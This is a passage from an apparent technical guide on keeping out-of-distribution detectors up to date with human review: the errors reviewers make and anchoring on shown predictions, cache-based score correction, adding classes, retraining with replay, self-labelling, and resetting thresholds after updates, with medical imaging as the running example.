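Suppose reviewers check 1,000 flagged inputs, of which 900 are OOD and 100 are ID, and they misjudge 5% of each kind. They correctly approve 95 of the ID inputs and wrongly approve 45 of the OOD inputs. Of the 140 approved additions, 45 (32%) are wrong, compared with 5 of the 860 rejections (0.6%).

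In general, if a share $\pi$ of the flagged inputs is OOD and reviewers err at a rate $e$, the share of approvals that are wrong is

$$\frac{\pi e}{\pi e + (1-\pi)(1-e)}$$

The rarer verdict is less reliable, as with the rare finds in an audit. This probably contributed to the errors among the 474 ImageNet pictures, because nearly all of the 50,000 pictures showed a known class, which made "no known class" the rare verdict.

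A better detector makes the problem worse because it raises fewer false alarms. A larger share of the flagged inputs is then truly OOD, so reviewers can correctly approve fewer of them.

| Share of flagged inputs that are OOD | Wrong approvals, one reviewer | Wrong approvals, two independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 17% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 32% | 2.4% |
| 95% | 50% | 5% |

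The last column assumes that both reviewers have to approve an input and that their errors are independent. They would both approve about 2 of the 900 OOD inputs ($900 \times 0.05^2$) and about 90 of the 100 ID inputs, so about 2.4% of the additions would be wrong. The system would lose about 10 usable examples instead of 5. The extra work is small, since the second reviewer only has to see the 140 inputs that the first one approved.

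Most research on update loops doesn't address reviewer error. Yamada and colleagues assume that the experts' labels are right and leave noisy feedback to future work, so their guarantee on the wrong acceptance rate doesn't cover incorrect labels.

### Why two reviewers make the same mistakes

Some inputs are harder than others, and reviewers tend to go wrong on the same ones. If $e_i$ is the chance that a reviewer errs on input $i$, and $e$ is the average of these chances, then two reviewers who never talk to each other will both err on a share of the inputs equal to

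$$e^2 + \mathrm{Var}(e_i)$$

The second term, the variance, measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 90 of the 900 OOD inputs closely resemble a known class, and each reviewer has a 41% chance of wrongly approving each of these and a 1% chance for each of the other 810. The average error rate is still 5%, but both reviewers now approve about 15 OOD inputs instead of 2. About 14% of the approved additions are wrong, which is less than half the rate with one reviewer but six times the rate if the reviewers' errors were independent.

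Difficulty does vary this much in practice. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026), 480 people labeled handwritten digits, with about six people per picture. Everyone who labeled a given picture agreed on 60% of ordinary digits, but on only 19% of digits that a computer had blended from two others. The majority label differed from the original label for about 3% of the ordinary digits and 33% of the blended ones. A model had assigned the blended digits' original labels, so the 33% reflects disagreement between people and a model, not human error. Still, the queue consists of pictures that a detector flagged as unusual, so it probably resembles the blended digits more than the ordinary ones.

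Reviewers can also make the same error because it has a common source. Volkov and colleagues gave all their annotators one table of class definitions, and they note that a wrong definition in it affects every picture of that class. A majority vote removes random slips but not a bias that most annotators have. Showing every reviewer the same AI suggestion has a similar effect. According to Beck and colleagues, earlier studies found that errors people make with such suggestions are more systematic than those they make on their own. When reviewers share errors, their agreement overstates their accuracy.

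### The pull of a displayed prediction

In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale while seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

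Other experiments found much weaker effects. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, compared annotators' agreement with and without hints from a model. Agreement was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo had 18 people label ambiguous surveillance videos. AI suggestions cut the average time by 23% and made annotators more consistent with each other, but the variety of labels they used hardly changed. Both results are reassuring about agreement, but neither study measured how often people followed a suggestion known to be wrong, as the mammography study did, and Gutiérrez and colleagues don't rule out subtler anchoring.

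The mammography result is more relevant to OOD review because the screen would display the classifier's guess, which is always wrong for an OOD input. If 900 of 1,000 flagged inputs are OOD, at least 90% of the displayed guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess biases the reviewer towards approving the input as a known class. Reviewers might learn to ignore guesses that are so often wrong, but none of these studies tested a queue like this.

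*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, allows a rough estimate of the damage. Participants first judged an image alone and then saw the AI's decision and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, feedback helps overall only if the AI is right more than 26% of the time. If it were right 10% of the time, accuracy would fall by about 3 points. For students, whose accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, the loss would be about 7 points.

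Reviewers' decisions also depend on how much effort the screen requires for each answer. When Beck and colleagues required people to type the correct figure after rejecting a suggestion, people rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors. Overall accuracy didn't suffer, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. A screen that requires a written reason for "outside scope" but only a click for "melanoma" would create the same bias towards approval, and in a queue that is 90% OOD, that bias causes more errors than it prevents. In the same experiment, a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

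### Fatigue and repetition

There is much less evidence on tired reviewers. Beck and colleagues' participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the other seven. The speedup could reflect practice as easily as fatigue, and everyone saw the same three tables first, so those tables may have needed more time regardless of order. Ten tables are also far fewer than a reviewer would see in a shift.

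*A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that repetitive labelling also makes people more likely to assign a label they have used recently. In a queue that is mostly OOD, a reviewer who has just rejected thirty pictures might reject a melanoma too, which would add a false counterexample. A team can check its own reviewers for this problem by comparing their accuracy on test items early and late in a shift.

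### How to reduce reviewer error

The most direct protection against anchoring is to hide the classifier's guess and the OOD score until the reviewer has recorded a first answer. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's answer either. A reviewer who knows that every picture in the queue was flagged will expect each one to be out of distribution. Mixing in the audit sample weakens that expectation. For the same reason, a second reviewer should get some rejected inputs along with the approved ones.

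Reviewers would miss some useful suggestions if the prediction stayed hidden. Volkov and colleagues describe difficult pictures on which a language model disagreed with their trained annotators. When the annotators looked again, they adopted the model's answer or added it to their own in about half the cases. Reviewers can therefore see the prediction after answering and change their answer if they have a reason to. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the first decision, the AI result and the final decision, then checking for changes from right to wrong as well as corrections. Reviewers should also record their confidence before seeing the prediction. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents who changed their confidence but not their rating did so mainly because they trusted the AI more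 than their own first judgment.

Disagreements between reviewers go to adjudication. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' procedure, two annotators label a picture independently, and if they disagree, a third joins them to discuss it. The picture then gets a label only if all three agree. This handles disagreements well, but if the first two annotators make the same mistake, nobody else checks it. That was a real risk in their project because both annotators saw the same model-generated description of each picture. A team can reduce this risk by sending a random share of the agreed approvals to a third person who hasn't seen the earlier answers.

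A team can measure how often reviewers err by seeding the queue with test items whose answers it already knows. Pavlovic and colleagues hid three easy digits among the pictures and excluded anyone who got one wrong. Easy items catch people who aren't paying attention, but they are a poor measure of accuracy on difficult inputs, as the gap between 82% and 31% in Beck and colleagues' experiment suggests. The seeds for an OOD queue should therefore include foreign inputs that resemble known classes. Many seeds are needed to estimate the error rate precisely. If a reviewer wrongly approves 5 of 100 foreign seeds, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. In the example with 900 OOD inputs, that would mean between 16% and 53% of approvals are wrong.

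Finally, reviewers need to be able to say they can't tell. Pavlovic and colleagues let people answer "unsure" for each digit, and on average 42% of annotators did so at least once for a blended digit, compared with 14% for an ordinary one. An "unsure" answer therefore helps identify inputs that need a second opinion, though some will remain unresolved even then. Rozumnyi and colleagues used image search, model descriptions and up to three trained annotators to review 2,597 difficult pictures, including the 474 already mentioned, and still left 37.7% of them undecided. If reviewers could only accept or reject, each of those undecided pictures would have become either a training example or a counterexample.

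## Putting approved examples into the model

The simplest way to use a reviewed example is to add it to a store that adjusts the scores of later inputs without changing the classifier. The most involved way is to retrain the classifier and rebuild the detector around it. An addition to the store takes effect immediately, and a team can undo it by deleting the example, so it makes sense to try the store first.

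*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) presents a maintenance loop that follows this order for safety classifiers, which screen content for large language models. A small added layer estimates how likely each prediction is to be wrong and corrects the likely errors. When the traffic changes, the loop first updates that layer. It fine-tunes the classifier only if the update doesn't fix the problem within a set number of labels. In the paper's deployment study, most drift episodes needed no change to the classifier.

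### A store that corrects scores

CHILD, the method of Ye and colleagues that handled the skin-lesion example, is a store of this kind. Pictures arrive one at a time, and physicians review at most 5% of them. To choose these, CHILD splits all the scores so far into a low group and a high group, at the cut $\tau$ that maximises

$$\sigma_b^2(\tau) = w_L\, w_H\, (\mu_H - \mu_L)^2$$

where $w_L$ and $w_H$ are the shares of scores in the two groups and $\mu_L$ and $\mu_H$ are the group averages. For the scores 0.40, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90, the cut falls between 0.50 and 0.80. CHILD then requests reviews for pictures that score in the band

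$$[\tau,\ \tau + \Delta], \qquad \Delta = Q_{1\%} - s_{\min}$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the lowest score so far and $Q_{1\%}$ is the score that 1% of pictures fall below. If the cut is at 0.70, the lowest score is 0.31 and the 1% mark is 0.37, the band runs from 0.70 to 0.76. It covers only the accepted side because an OOD picture that passes does the most harm. On the skin lesions, this gave better and steadier results than a band below the cut or on both sides of it.

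The rule finds a cut even when every picture is in-distribution, so physicians then review ordinary cases. The band's width also depends on the single lowest score recorded. One black picture with a score of 0.05 would widen the band in the example from 0.06 to 0.32, and physicians could then use up the review budget on pictures far from the cut. A team can avoid this by removing damaged pictures before computing the band.

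After each review, CHILD stores the picture's features in an ID cache or an OOD cache and corrects later scores as in the skin-lesion example: $s_{\mathrm{final}} = s + 0.08\,(S_{\mathrm{ID}} - S_{\mathrm{OOD}} + H)$. If the similarities lie between 0 and 1, the correction can move a score by at most $0.08 \times 2 = 0.16$. With a threshold of 0.70, a basal cell carcinoma that scores 0.90 will therefore still pass, however many similar carcinomas are in the OOD cache.

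Ye and colleagues tested CHILD on four medical image collections. The table gives FPR95 for the underlying detector alone, for the same store filled with program-generated labels, and for CHILD with reviewed labels.

| Collection | No store | Machine-made labels | Reviewed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019) | 85.37% | 81.34% | 67.74% |
| Skin diseases (SD-198) | 75.72% | 74.35% | 73.73% |
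| Colorectal tissue (NCT-CRC) | 51.31% | 45.67% | 22.36% |
| Breast tissue (BreakHis) | 78.13% | 80.21% | 77.24% |
| Average | 72.63% | 70.39% | 60.26% |

Nearly all of the average gain came from the skin lesions and the colorectal tissue. Reviewing 5% of the pictures hardly helped on the other two collections. Even after the improvement, an average of six in ten foreign inputs would pass.

Machine-made labels produced less than a fifth of the average gain from reviewed labels, and on breast tissue they were worse than having no store. This suggests that correct labels matter more than the store itself. But the experiment used benchmark labels in place of physicians' reviews, so the "reviewed" labels always matched the benchmark. Mistakes by physicians would narrow the gap, by an amount that can't be determined from this experiment.

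The fixed push $H$, which applies only to close matches, was also important. Without it, the average FPR95 was 66.03%. On the skin lesions, AUROC levelled off when physicians reviewed about 1% of the pictures, and reviewing more than 5% brought only marginal gains.

### When a correct example makes the detector worse

Adding correctly labelled examples can make a classifier worse. Abbas and colleagues' factory-inspection detector improved greatly on toothbrushes when it stored every patch of each cleared picture. But the same procedure lowered AUROC in six of 15 product categories, and the drop was statistically significant in four. The stores for those six categories already covered normal appearance well, so most new patches were near-duplicates, and adding them changed decisions that had been correct.

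Abbas and colleagues therefore added a novelty gate. A patch $p$ from a cleared picture enters the store $M$ only if

$$\min_{m \in M} \lVert p - m \rVert > \tau_{\mathrm{nov}}$$

where $\tau_{\mathrm{nov}}$ is the median distance between normal patches and their nearest neighbours in the original store. The gate adapts to how much the store already covers. For each cleared picture of a tile it admitted 65 of the 784 patches on average, and for each metal nut 271. It removed the significant harm in every category except grids, which still lost 0.031. It also reduced the toothbrush gain from 0.146 to 0.101, because some of the patches that it excluded had been useful.

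Corrections helped most when the store was small. Starting from ten pictures per category (78 patches), they significantly improved 12 of the 15 categories. They closed a median of 66% of the gap to a store built from the full training set. Small stores are also the most vulnerable to reviewer error. Without the gate, one defective picture approved by mistake adds 784 patches, ten times as many as the store began with. In a store near the method's limit of 12,000 patches, those patches would make up less than 7% of the total. If a team can get second opinions only for a while, they are most useful in the first weeks.

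A store can also give a false impression of progress. A stored picture matches its own patches, so the detector's results on reviewed pictures become nearly perfect whether or not it has learned anything general. These results improved even in categories where results on other pictures got worse. The team therefore has to measure progress on pictures that were never stored.

### Adding a class by storing its average

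CHILD's store can stop the system from calling a basal cell carcinoma a melanoma, but it can't add carcinoma to the classifier's possible answers. Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning After Model Deployment*, add new answers without training a network. Their method, PLDA, uses a large pretrained network that never changes to turn each picture into a list of features $z$. It represents each class by the average $\mu_i$ of its examples and assumes that every class spreads around its average in the same pattern, which the developers estimate before deployment. When a person labels a picture as class $i$, which already has $n_i$ examples, the average becomes

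$$\mu_i \leftarrow \frac{n_i\,\mu_i + z}{n_i + 1}$$

If four examples average 2.0 on some feature and a fifth has the value 4.0, the new average is 2.4. If the example with the value 4.0 were instead the thirtieth, it would raise an average of 2.0 by only 0.07. A single wrong label therefore matters less as a class grows, whereas in CHILD's cache it fully affects every picture that resembles the mislabeled one.

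PLDA predicts a new class only once the class has 30 labelled examples. Until then the class counts as OOD, but its provisional average helps to find more examples, because any picture close to it goes to a person. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, these provisional averages raised the detector's F-score from 74.5 to 79.7. The F-score combines the share of flags that are right with the share of OOD inputs flagged. Kaymak and colleagues tried requirements from 10 to 50 examples. Requiring 30 examples instead of 50 reduced the number of questions to people by about 26% and accuracy by 0.36%.

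PLDA started with half of the CIFAR-100 classes, learned the rest from at most 50 examples each, and reached 85.3% accuracy, close to the 89.7% of a network fine-tuned on all the classes together. With a smaller pretrained network, the figures were 62.6% and 72.4%. Averages are enough only if the pretrained features already separate the new class from the others, which a team can check on its first few dozen examples. The labels again came from the dataset, so nobody has shown how well the 30-example rule works when human reviewers make mistakes.

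PLDA can't overwrite an old class because each class has a separate average, but accuracy on old classes falls slightly as there are more classes to choose from. If a person identifies a flagged picture as one of the original classes, the program discards the answer and learns nothing from the false alarm, so melanomas from a new camera would keep going to the dermatologist.

### Retraining with active monitoring

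If the existing features don't separate the new class, the network itself has to be retrained. Lukina and colleagues describe a complete procedure called active monitoring, which replaces the earlier monitor's yes-or-no boxes with a distance.

1. The program records the outputs of a chosen layer of neurons for the training examples and groups each class's outputs into clusters. For a new input with outputs $p$, it computes the distance to a cluster with centre $c$ and half-widths $r$ as
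$$d = \max_i \frac{|p_i - c_i|}{r_i}$$
and keeps the smallest distance to any cluster of the predicted class. Suppose the centre is (0.40, 0.48) and the half-widths are 0.12 and 0.03. An input at (0.46, 0.54) is half a width away on the first neuron and two widths away on the second, so its distance is 2.
2. If the distance exceeds a limit, which starts at 1, the program asks a person for the correct label.
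3. The labelled input joins the training data. If the prediction was right after all, the warning was a false alarm. When fewer than 90% of warnings are right, the program moves the cluster centres and loosens the limit for that class.
4. Once a new class has enough labelled examples, the program removes the network's output layer, attaches a larger one, and trains the new network on all the collected data. It also retrains if accuracy on reviewed inputs falls too far.
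5. The program builds new clusters from the retrained network's outputs, and monitoring resumes.

This design shows the person the network's prediction along with the distance, which encourages the anchoring found in the mammography experiment. A clinic would also want to change the fourth step, which adds a class once enough examples have accumulated, without anyone deciding whether the scope statement should include it. A person has to make that decision, though reaching the required count can prompt it.

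The number of examples required was usually 5% of the average class size in the training data, which is 300 for handwritten digits and about 46 for traffic signs. For CIFAR10, the researchers used 1%, or 50 examples. They limited the total number of labels and started each network with about half of the classes. The table gives the results over five runs.

| Images | Classes at start / in all | Label budget | Most classes learned | Accuracy, adapted network | Accuracy, trained on all classes |
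|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 5 / 10 | 3,000 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 5 / 10 | 3,000 | 9 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 5 / 10 | 2,500 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 22 / 43 | 1,960 | 37 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST) | 24 / 47 | 11,280 | 42 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The adapted network nearly matched full training on traffic signs but fell far short on CIFAR10. One likely reason is that signs of one type look nearly alike, so 46 examples cover most of the variation, whereas 50 photographs of dogs don't. The traffic-sign network never learned at least six of the signs, which must have made up little or none of the test set.

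The original network was trained on five of CIFAR10's ten classes. Its accuracy on those five was 0.83, and it could never be right about the others, so it would score about 0.42 over all ten. Adaptation raised that to 0.54. If accuracy on the old classes had stayed at 0.83, accuracy on the new ones would be only 0.25. Either the network learned the new classes badly or it lost some accuracy on the old ones, and the average can't show which. Lukina and colleagues intend the retrained network to assist the monitor, not to replace the original classifier.

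The monitor used its label budget well on most datasets. On handwritten digits, 81% of its warnings were correct, compared with 60% for the plain boxes and 71% for a cutoff on the softmax probability. On traffic signs, the softmax cutoff did better, with 75% correct compared with the monitor's 67%. These figures assume a person who always knows the right answer and gives it immediately.

### Why the detector has to change with the classifier

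If the clinic adds basal cell carcinoma to the classifier but not to the detector, the detector keeps flagging carcinomas that the classifier could now diagnose. If it adds the class only to the detector, the system accepts carcinomas and reports them as one of the four old classes, which is much more dangerous.

Retraining also changes the features the network computes, so features stored from the old network are no longer comparable with those of new inputs. The team has to run the reviewed pictures through the new network, which it can do only if it kept them. It also has to recalibrate the threshold, and it may refit the score with confirmed OOD examples. Rebuilding a detector can take longer than retraining the classifier. For CIFAR10, Lukina and colleagues needed about 4 minutes on a laptop processor to retrain the network and 41 minutes to rebuild the detector.

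Even a rebuilt detector can work less well for old classes than for new ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026) trained networks on one group of classes after another without keeping old pictures, and used the next group as OOD inputs. The detector confused OOD inputs with older known classes far more often than with recent ones. Accepting 95% of inputs from the older classes required a threshold so low that many more OOD inputs passed. In the skin-lesion system, adding carcinomas could therefore send more ordinary moles to the dermatologist or let more OOD lesions through, even if the classifier still diagnosed moles correctly.

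Better classification didn't solve this problem. On CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, Udayangani and colleagues replaced the standard output layer with one made of many narrow, bell-shaped responses, so that learning a new species has little effect on distant responses. Average accuracy rose from 68.0% to 78.4%, but FPR95 fell only from 68.7% to 63.5%. They then made the responses narrower for older groups of species, which tightened the boundary around those species and lowered FPR95 to 58.0% with almost no loss of accuracy. Also considering how well an input matched any learned group as a whole lowered it to 55.8%. The detector still accepts more than half of the foreign inputs at that rate, so it needs an audit sample after every update, with results broken down by class.

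### Replaying old examples

A network that trains only on new examples tends to lose what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Training changes parameters that the old classes also depend on, and with no old examples in the data, nothing corrects the damage. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) measures the loss separately for each class $c$:

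$$F_c = \frac{A_c^{\mathrm{init}} - A_c}{A_c^{\mathrm{init}}}$$

Here $A_c^{\mathrm{init}}$ is the test accuracy for the class when the network first learned it, and $A_c$ is the accuracy now. If accuracy on melanoma falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the network has lost a quarter of its initial accuracy on that class. A value of 1 means the network no longer recognises the class at all.

The usual remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of the old classes into the training data for the new one. The program minimises a weighted sum of the error on the new examples and the error on the old ones, usually with equal weights. If the clinic adds a fifth class to four old ones, equal weights give the new class half of the total weight and each old class an eighth on average. The team may want to give the old classes more, since missing a melanoma is as serious as before.

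Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, measured how much old data is needed for replay. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 in ten steps of ten classes each. They compared using replay during continued training to retraining from scratch on the same stored examples.

| Share of old examples kept | Accuracy, continued training with replay | Accuracy, retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|
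| 4% | 48.6% | 46.2% |
| 20% | 66.1% | 64.7% |
| 40% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 60% | 73.3% | 76.0% |
| 80% | 75.7% | 78.9% |

Keeping 40% of the old examples instead of 4% adds 23 points, but keeping 80% adds only 4 more. With 60% or more, training a new network from scratch works better than updating the existing one. The old examples then dominate the training data, and because the existing network already fits them, its parameters hardly change and it has more difficulty learning new classes.

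Cho and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the least active parameters halfway back to their earlier values shortly after training begins, then averaging the parameters over the rest of the training. With 80% of the old data, accuracy rose to 77.7%, still slightly below retraining from scratch. Continued training is attractive because it is cheaper. They put the price of a machine with eight high-end graphics processors at over $30 an hour, and a terabyte of storage at under $25 a month. A clinic with a small classifier and a complete archive has little need for these savings and can retrain on everything.

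Very small stores of replay examples are inadequate. In *CARES* (2026), a study of how to choose examples for replay, increasing the store from 200 to 1,000 examples raised final accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 9.8% to 19.9%. When the classifier was also given the group of classes each picture came from, accuracy was 63.6% with 200 examples and 73.6% with 1,000. Most errors were therefore confusions between classes learned at different times. A deployed classifier doesn't have this information, so a team should test old and new classes together.

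### Anchoring to the previous model

A team that can't keep the old data, for example because patients agreed to only one use of their pictures, can still keep a frozen copy of the old model and penalise the new one for departing from it. The simplest version trains the new model to match the old one's outputs, and this has worked badly in recent comparisons. A method of this kind had the lowest accuracy of the seven alternatives that Kaymak and colleagues tested.

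*DiPACT* (Pandey, Nguyen et al., 2026) uses the old model more selectively. Its system finds flakes of extremely thin materials in microscope images and reports how many atomic layers each flake has. It learns five materials one after another without replaying old images. Experts review the correct description of each image, and the program makes a wrong version by changing one detail, such as calling a two-layer flake three-layered. The margin $s_j$ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct version for image $j$, and it is negative when the model prefers the wrong one.

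DiPACT groups all the images that involve the same correction and combines their margins with a smooth minimum:

$$C = -\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-s_j/\tau}\right)$$

With $\tau = 1$ and margins of 3, 3 and −1, the ordinary average is 1.67, but $C$ is only 0.06. The misclassified image determines $C$ almost entirely, and it receives 96% of the group's weight in the next training step. Training pushes $C$ above $a$, the value that a frozen reference model gets on the same images, by minimising $-\log \sigma(\beta(C - a))$. Here $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the penalty changes.

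For corrections that involve an old class, the reference is the model from before the update. That model was not trained on the new classes, so for those the reference is a copy given ordinary fine-tuning on the new data. In a smaller experiment on layers of graphite, using both references gave an AP50 score of 21.1, against 19.0 with only the previous model and 17.9 with only the fine-tuned copy. AP50 measures how well a model detects objects, counting a detection as correct when the class is right and the box overlaps the true one by at least half.

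After training on all five materials, DiPACT's average AP50 was 39.2, compared with 24.0 for plain fine-tuning and 13.5 for the method that imitates old outputs. On tungsten diselenide, the second material, DiPACT scored 50.5 and plain fine-tuning scored zero. One material had fewer than five targets in the test images. Excluding it widens the gap, with DiPACT averaging 30.2 and plain fine-tuning 11.2. On the newest material, DiPACT scored slightly lower than plain fine-tuning, 13.7 against 15.8, which may be because it also preserves what the model learned about the earlier ones.

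Pandey and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the new model can reverse a correct preference of the old one. The proof requires the current training data to cover the kinds of comparison it protects. A clinic that adds carcinomas could meet this condition if it still receives new pictures of moles and melanomas. If an update contains only the new class, the guarantee does not cover the old ones, and the team has to rely on tests.

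### Can the detector label its own data?

All of these methods need people to supply labels, but some detectors update themselves from the inputs they encounter in use. *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the detector on which Ye and colleagues built CHILD. It keeps a list of the inputs with the lowest scores so far, treats them as OOD, and lowers the score of anything that resembles them. A related method, *DCAC* (2026), keeps a separate list for each known class. It adds an input when the classifier is more uncertain about it than about 95% of the training examples, so ordinary inputs can end up on the lists too.

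OODD works well when foreign inputs look very different from known ones. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and digits, textures and scenes as foreign inputs, its FPR95 was 24.7%, against 53.7% for a nearest-neighbour detector that doesn't update. When the foreign inputs were similar small photographs, its FPR95 was 57.0%, slightly worse than the 55.5% of a detector that uses only the classifier's highest raw score. In Ye and colleagues' skin-lesion test, OODD did worse than a detector that uses the highest softmax probability. Its list contains inputs that the detector already scores as unusual, so it does little to help detect a carcinoma that looks like a melanoma.

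Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, go further and let each version of a detector label the data for the next. The first version learns only from known pictures, such as healthy chest X-rays. After each batch of new pictures, the current detector labels everything collected since deployment, using a threshold that accepts 95% of the training data, and a new detector learns from the result. The new detector's score is a mixture:

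$$s_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,s_t^{-} + \alpha_t\,s_t^{+}, \qquad \alpha_t = \min\left(1, \frac{N_{\mathrm{OOD}}}{300}\right)$$

In this formula, a higher score means a *less* familiar picture. The first part, $s^-$, compares a picture's distance from the known examples with its distance from the supposed OOD examples, and gives the second distance little weight while there are few supposed OOD examples. The second part, $s^+$, is a neural network trained to separate the two groups. Its weight grows as supposed OOD examples are added, and once there are 300, the score depends on $s^+$ alone.

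Doorenbos and colleagues averaged FPR95 over the whole deployment. On chest X-rays, their updating detector averaged 34.9%, against 53.8% for an established detector that never updated. Across three kinds of medical image, the averages were 44.8% for theirs and 57.4% for the fixed detector. Part of the gain may come from a better starting score, since the two detectors differed before any updates. Self-labelling also isn't safe in general, since four of the six other updating methods in the comparison did worse on average than the fixed detector.

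The number of wrong labels helps explain why. Each batch had 40 healthy chest X-rays and 10 diseased ones, which counted as OOD. Suppose the first detector has an FPR95 of 54%. On average, it flags 2 healthy X-rays and 4.6 diseased ones per batch, so 30% of its "OOD" labels are wrong. It also accepts 5.4 diseased X-rays, which then count as healthy. If only 1% of the X-rays were diseased, more than 90% of the "OOD" labels would be wrong, and the next detector would learn to reject X-rays of healthy patients. Doorenbos and colleagues tested shares of diseased X-rays from 10% to 50%, so their results don't cover that case.

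Accepted errors can cause more errors. When a diseased picture labelled healthy joins the known examples, similar pictures lie closer to a known example, so the next detector is more likely to accept them too. Relabelling all the collected data at every step gives the program a chance to correct early mistakes, but it still judges them by scores that those mistakes have influenced. A physician's label, like an audit sample, does not depend on those scores.

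Self-labelling also can't add a diagnosis. It can place a group of carcinomas on the OOD side, but a person still has to name them and decide whether the clinic wants the system to diagnose them. A team that uses self-labelling can have people review a random sample of the machine-made labels on both sides before each update. If 12% of the "healthy" labels were wrong, as in the X-ray example, a sample of 50 of them would include about six diseased pictures.

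## Resetting the acceptance threshold after an update

Suppose the skin-lesion system has a threshold of 0.70 and has just stored some approved melanomas from a new camera. Before the update, a basal cell carcinoma with a score of 0.60 went to the dermatologist. If its similarity is 0.90 to one of the new melanomas and 0.40 to the nearest counterexample, CHILD's correction adds $0.08 \times (0.90 - 0.40 + 1) = 0.12$. The carcinoma now scores 0.72, so the system classifies it instead of referring it. The acceptance region has grown even though the threshold hasn't changed, so the team has to set the threshold again.

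### Why an old threshold loses its meaning

A threshold is set on the scale of one particular score, and an update can change that scale. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six small language models that decide when a program should offer its user a hint. The threshold that keeps false alarms at 2% differs more than threefold between the models. One model lost 28 points of F-score when the researchers ran it at another model's threshold. The models' headline scores didn't predict how much the false-alarm rate would change after a swap, or in which direction.

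A team can reduce the need to reset thresholds by converting every new score to a fixed scale. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) does this for detectors of malicious inputs. After each retraining, the developers fit a conversion so that a given threshold always flags the same share of harmless inputs. Other programs can then keep their thresholds between releases. Because the conversion uses only harmless inputs, the same technique in an OOD detector would hold the known acceptance rate steady, but the wrong acceptance rate could still change.

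There is also a quick check for whether an update has moved the scores. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes it for small detectors attached to a larger model. The team runs stored harmless inputs through the old and new models, takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each set of scores, and treats both sets as bell curves. For an OOD score, the share of known inputs flagged at threshold $\lambda$ would be

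$$\Phi\left(\frac{\lambda - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If known lesions averaged 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.08 before the update, a threshold of 0.70 flagged 3% of them. If they now average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.10, it flags 16%. This check needs no new labels, but it too covers only known inputs.

A threshold can become inaccurate even without an update. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) tested thresholds set on training data to flag 10% of known inputs. On average, they flagged 19.4% of new known inputs, because these varied in slightly different ways from the training data.

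Balachandran also built a method that corrects the threshold using unlabelled inputs. It kept false alarms under the 10% limit in all 1,695 tests, but typically caught only about two thirds as many OOD inputs as an ideal threshold would. Some loss is unavoidable because a rise in unusual inputs may come from known inputs that have drifted or from OOD inputs that resemble the most unusual known ones. Balachandran proves that the two cases can produce identical unlabelled data, so no program can tell them apart without labels, though a dermatologist who looks at the pictures often can.

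### Why accepting 95% of known inputs isn't enough

Developers usually set the threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs, because they have many ID inputs and few OOD ones before release. This fixes the known acceptance rate but doesn't control the wrong acceptance rate. Yamada and colleagues report wrong acceptance rates from 32% to 91% at such thresholds, with CIFAR-10 as the known data.

In a simulation by Vishwakarma and colleagues, ID scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5.5, and OOD scores follow one with a mean of −6, both with a standard deviation of 4. With these distributions, a threshold of −1.08 accepts 95% of ID inputs and 11% of OOD inputs. If the OOD mean rises to −5, the same threshold accepts 16% of OOD inputs. It still accepts 95% of ID inputs, so a team that checks only those would see no change.

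To hold wrong acceptances at 5% in the original simulation, the team would have to raise the threshold to 0.58, which would lower known acceptance to 89%. The team would need the scores of OOD inputs the system receives in use to find that threshold.

### Reviewing everything first

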